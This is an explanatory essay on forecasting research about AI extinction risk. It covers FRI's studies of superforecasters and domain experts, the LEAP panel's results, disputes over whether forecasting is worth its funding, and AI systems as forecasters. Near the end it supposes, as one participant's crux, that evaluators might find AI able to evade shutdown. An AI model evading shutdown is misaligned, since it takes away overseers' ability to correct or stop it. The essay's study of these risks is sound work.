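Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to beliefs that go beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would disappear within a few decades. They reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, new technologies take a long time to spread, and past predictions of technological doom have mostly failed. The concerned group found it stranger to claim that people could go on living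 safely beside something much smarter than themselves. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute draws a comparison with the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

A participant called Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure." Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With invented numbers, four steps toward extinction with a 20% chance each give a 0.16% risk of extinction. Four conditions for survival with a 90% chance each give a 66% chance of survival, or a 34% risk of extinction.

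Both calculations depend on a chain of steps, which complicates FRI's finding that the concerned trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did. The skeptics objected to theories with no real-world confirmation. They expected something to happen that the theory had missed, so they wanted to see dangerous behavior before they believed in it. The concerned thought nothing in history resembled advanced AI closely enough to be a guide, so they relied on reasoning about how such systems would work.

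The difference between the two approaches was clear on a call between Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, from the concerned group. Blake doubted that existing safeguards were good enough and didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how these views fitted together. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to the countless possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why people should turn out fine in 99% of those. Neither had an answer that satisfied the other, and Wesley thought that forecasting questions couldn't resolve most of their disagreement.

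It is less certain that a general difference in worldview explains the disagreement rather than just describing it. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT but not in this study, said we would first need to know whether the concerned also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts in the skeptic group, offered an explanation that doesn't imply bias. Nobody has ever built a technology that could kill everyone, so skeptics can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. FRI has proposed testing whether the same difference appears in other debates, but no one has done so yet.

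### What the failure to persuade is evidence of

Mathers still thought the result counted against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and theirs had failed to persuade careful people with good forecasting records who had spent many hours on it. Mathers also thought the concerned had more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. The superforecasters had little to lose by raising their forecasts to 2% or 3%. Mathers did not claim that the true risk is one in a thousand, and added that even a risk that small would justify spending more on AI safety.

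Lawsen objected that FRI had chosen these superforecasters because they confidently disagreed, so failing to persuade them is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. Their track records also came from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and several concerned participants had records that were as good or better. Lawsen expected the skeptics to do slightly better as a group on such questions over the next two years, but doubted that this would be much evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Sanders accepted the point about selection but still found the result somewhat informative, because the skeptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points.

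Mathers then noted that the XPT's superforecasters, a much less selected group, had not become more worried after exposure to the arguments either. Their initial risk estimates were only a little higher than those of the skeptics in the 2023 study, so Mathers concluded that less skeptical superforecasters would probably also have kept their views through the longer debate. The XPT figures give this some support, since the median superforecaster's estimate was already below the 1% limit that FRI used to recruit skeptics.

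Even so, the two studies don't combine as neatly as Mathers suggests. The XPT had the fairer sample, but its discussion was hurried and patchy. The 2023 study had a thorough discussion but only nine superforecasters, all from the skeptical end. Nobody has put superforecasters who start at 2% or 5% through 80 hours of argument. The skeptics also failed to persuade 11 well-informed people, some of whom were excellent forecasters themselves. Without Mathers's assumption that the concerned are the more biased side, each side's failure to persuade the other counts equally against its arguments.

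## Have later outcomes and forecasts shown who is right or closed the gap?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, so FRI could check forecasts against events. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from September 2025, lists the probabilities they had given to four results that came about:

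| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but even they had given these results only about a one-in-four chance on average. The four results are not fully independent, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that trend was likely to miss all four.

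Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts missed by more.

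Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

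FRI also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views about long-run risk, and every correlation was close to zero. If the most accurate participants had mostly given high estimates, or mostly low ones, that would have been a reason to favor their view. But people often scored well by expecting little change, and such scores may be a poor measure of the judgment that AI risk requires. The lack of a pattern therefore doesn't mean that both sides are equally likely to be right about extinction.

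The superforecasters' errors on AI progress do not show that they were wrong about the danger. In the 2023 study, skeptics and concerned participants gave nearly the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, so unexpectedly fast progress is stronger evidence against the skeptics' timeline than against their belief that people would survive powerful AI. It should still weaken that belief somewhat. When FRI asked the XPT's superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose about fourfold.

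### A larger panel of experts

The XPT had only about 30 AI experts, all volunteers. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, has 339. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 76 people from the AI industry and 119 who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

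In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 69% of the forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists also differed little as groups, though individuals within each group disagreed widely. Most forecasts were for much less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

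FRI misdescribed one of these early results. The survey outlined slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an answer of 23% can reflect very different beliefs. Someone should give it if they are certain that 23% of a divided panel would choose "rapid", or if they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and otherwise nobody will.

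FRI corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers complained, but maintained that the main findings stood. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents had probably misread the long question, and recommended asking for the probability directly. If titotal is right, the 23% mixes answers to two different questions, and nobody can recover a probability from it. An earlier post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), had objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI.

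### Agreement about progress, but not necessarily about catastrophe

By the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters had similar expectations about when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups surveyed gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

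The superforecasters had also changed their minds more than the experts. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, FRI asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference by about half. The two groups had not moved comparably closer during months of argument in the XPT. The most likely cause is nine months of visible progress in AI, although FRI did not isolate the reason.

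On one measure, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. The evaluator METR estimates the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the hours a human expert would need. Superforecasters expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 hours among experts. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

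The next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, covered harm from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks to be the most common causes. If LEAP's superforecasters are similar to those surveyed in 2022, a general belief that AI is harmless can't explain the low extinction forecasts that superforecasters gave that year.

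FRI also asked about catastrophe, defined as in the XPT, and had panelists assume a particular pace of progress up to 2030. These are the experts' medians:

| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

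These LEAP figures don't show that experts have become less worried since the XPT, whose AI experts gave 12% for 2100. The definition is the same, but XPT forecasters did not have to assume any particular pace of progress, and the experts were different people. Many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism, so a lower figure from a broader panel may reflect only who answered. The 2023 study is even less comparable because it used a narrower definition and hand-picked opponents. The LEAP figures also don't show whether the gap between the groups has closed, since FRI's summary gives the catastrophe medians for experts alone.

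LEAP's forecasts suggest that the speed of progress matters more to experts than the 2023 results implied. In the 2023 study, individual capability milestones barely changed either group's risk estimates. LEAP's median expert put the risk by 2100 five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. The results may differ because the rapid scenario combines many developments that the earlier study asked about separately. Panelists explained that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

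### Early results from the panel's forecasts

Mathematics has provided the most dramatic test so far. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert said 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

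Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, 60% was not a bad forecast. It would earn a Brier score of 0.32, better than the 0.5 for a coin toss. The date was more surprising, because a 60% chance over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance in the first year, if the chance is the same in each year that the problems are still unsolved. More recent forecasts were no better on timing. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year.

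Todd, who is also a LEAP panelist, found several such misses in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that experts had done somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

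Todd's examples are not a full scoring of LEAP, because he selected them and had personally answered several of the questions. They also include a success for the more cautious forecasters, most of whom correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

People who expect advanced AI soon seem to have judged the benchmarks better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But Nardo (2026) warns in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters with excellent records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. The dispute over catastrophe depends heavily on how governments and companies will respond to dangerous AI, so accuracy on benchmarks can settle only part of it.

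### Rosenberg's assessment and his critics

Rosenberg shares some of the disappointment. By late April 2026 he had posted a long reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The writer, whom commenters called Marcus, had once been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. Marcus estimated that donors linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on FRI. Marcus argued that supporters should be able to point to better decisions that resulted from this spending, as other charities can point to hens out of cages or children saved from malaria, and suspected that forecasting survived because the community enjoyed it.

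In *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"* (2026), Rosenberg wrote that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it." He had been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI capabilities. He thought documenting their errors was useful, but that identifying people whose forecasts deserve trust would help much more. FRI was trying to do this through LEAP.

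Rosenberg was also surprised by how few experts in industry and policy predicted the transformative effects that company leaders and AI safety researchers commonly discuss. LEAP is a weaker test than its size suggests because it has few forecasts from people who expect a transformation. He plans to recruit more of them.

Rosenberg said FRI had informed AI companies' policies for handling increasingly capable models and had advised senior US national security officials, but that he could share few details. His best public example was that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, had called for proposals for better AI benchmarks. XPT participants had expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on them had not been a crux for disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg said FRI had been told that these findings helped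 inspire the call.

That decision was real, but the grantmaker that made it also funds FRI. In the same discussion, Rosenberg acknowledged that FRI mostly shows the confidential evidence to its funders and lets them judge it. Outsiders can't check whether the advice changed what companies or officials did, or whether any change was for the better. Rosenberg compared FRI to Our World in Data and to think tanks, whose benefits are also spread out. The comparison explains why FRI's benefits are hard to measure, but it doesn't show that they are large.

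Other commenters on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* defended parts of the field. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argued that the value of forecasting lies in making an institution state its disagreements and break its reasoning into steps. The grantmaker doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%. Coefficient Giving had recently closed its forecasting fund, which one commenter said had granted $15.9 million in 2025. Another thought forecasting projects would now have to compete with other work for the same money.

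A different critic told Rosenberg that a 1% chance of extinction was "ludicrous" and that FRI's advice might have made company policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks from AI, on which superforecasters and domain experts have so far largely agreed. If so, the disagreement about long-run risk may not have distorted that advice, and companies can plan for some nearer dangers before the two sides agree about extinction.

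### Could AI forecasters find better cruxes?

Rosenberg's main hope is that AI will soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. This would help the search for cruxes because AI could produce huge numbers of conditional forecasts, a task people find tedious. Finding cruxes without AI is laborious. Before the 2023 study, FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about extinction risk. The questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, but that comparison used forecasts from only eight superforecasters.

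AI is already close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but FRI itself says that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

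Live competition gives better evidence. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

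Cruxes require conditional forecasts, which are harder than ordinary ones. Alexander, who talked to FRI's staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them in about late 2025. In November 2026 the staff still thought AI was worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, and they were preparing a better test. They are also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome differs.

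Like people, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so they are least dependable on the subject where Rosenberg most wants help. Even a perfect forecaster would not know which discovery would change a particular skeptic's mind. In the 2023 study, Kim would have become far more worried if evaluators found that AI could evade shutdown, while Blake's view would hardly have changed. AI could propose thousands of questions and discard the weak ones, but FRI would still have to ask people like Kim and Blake how the answers to the rest would change their views.
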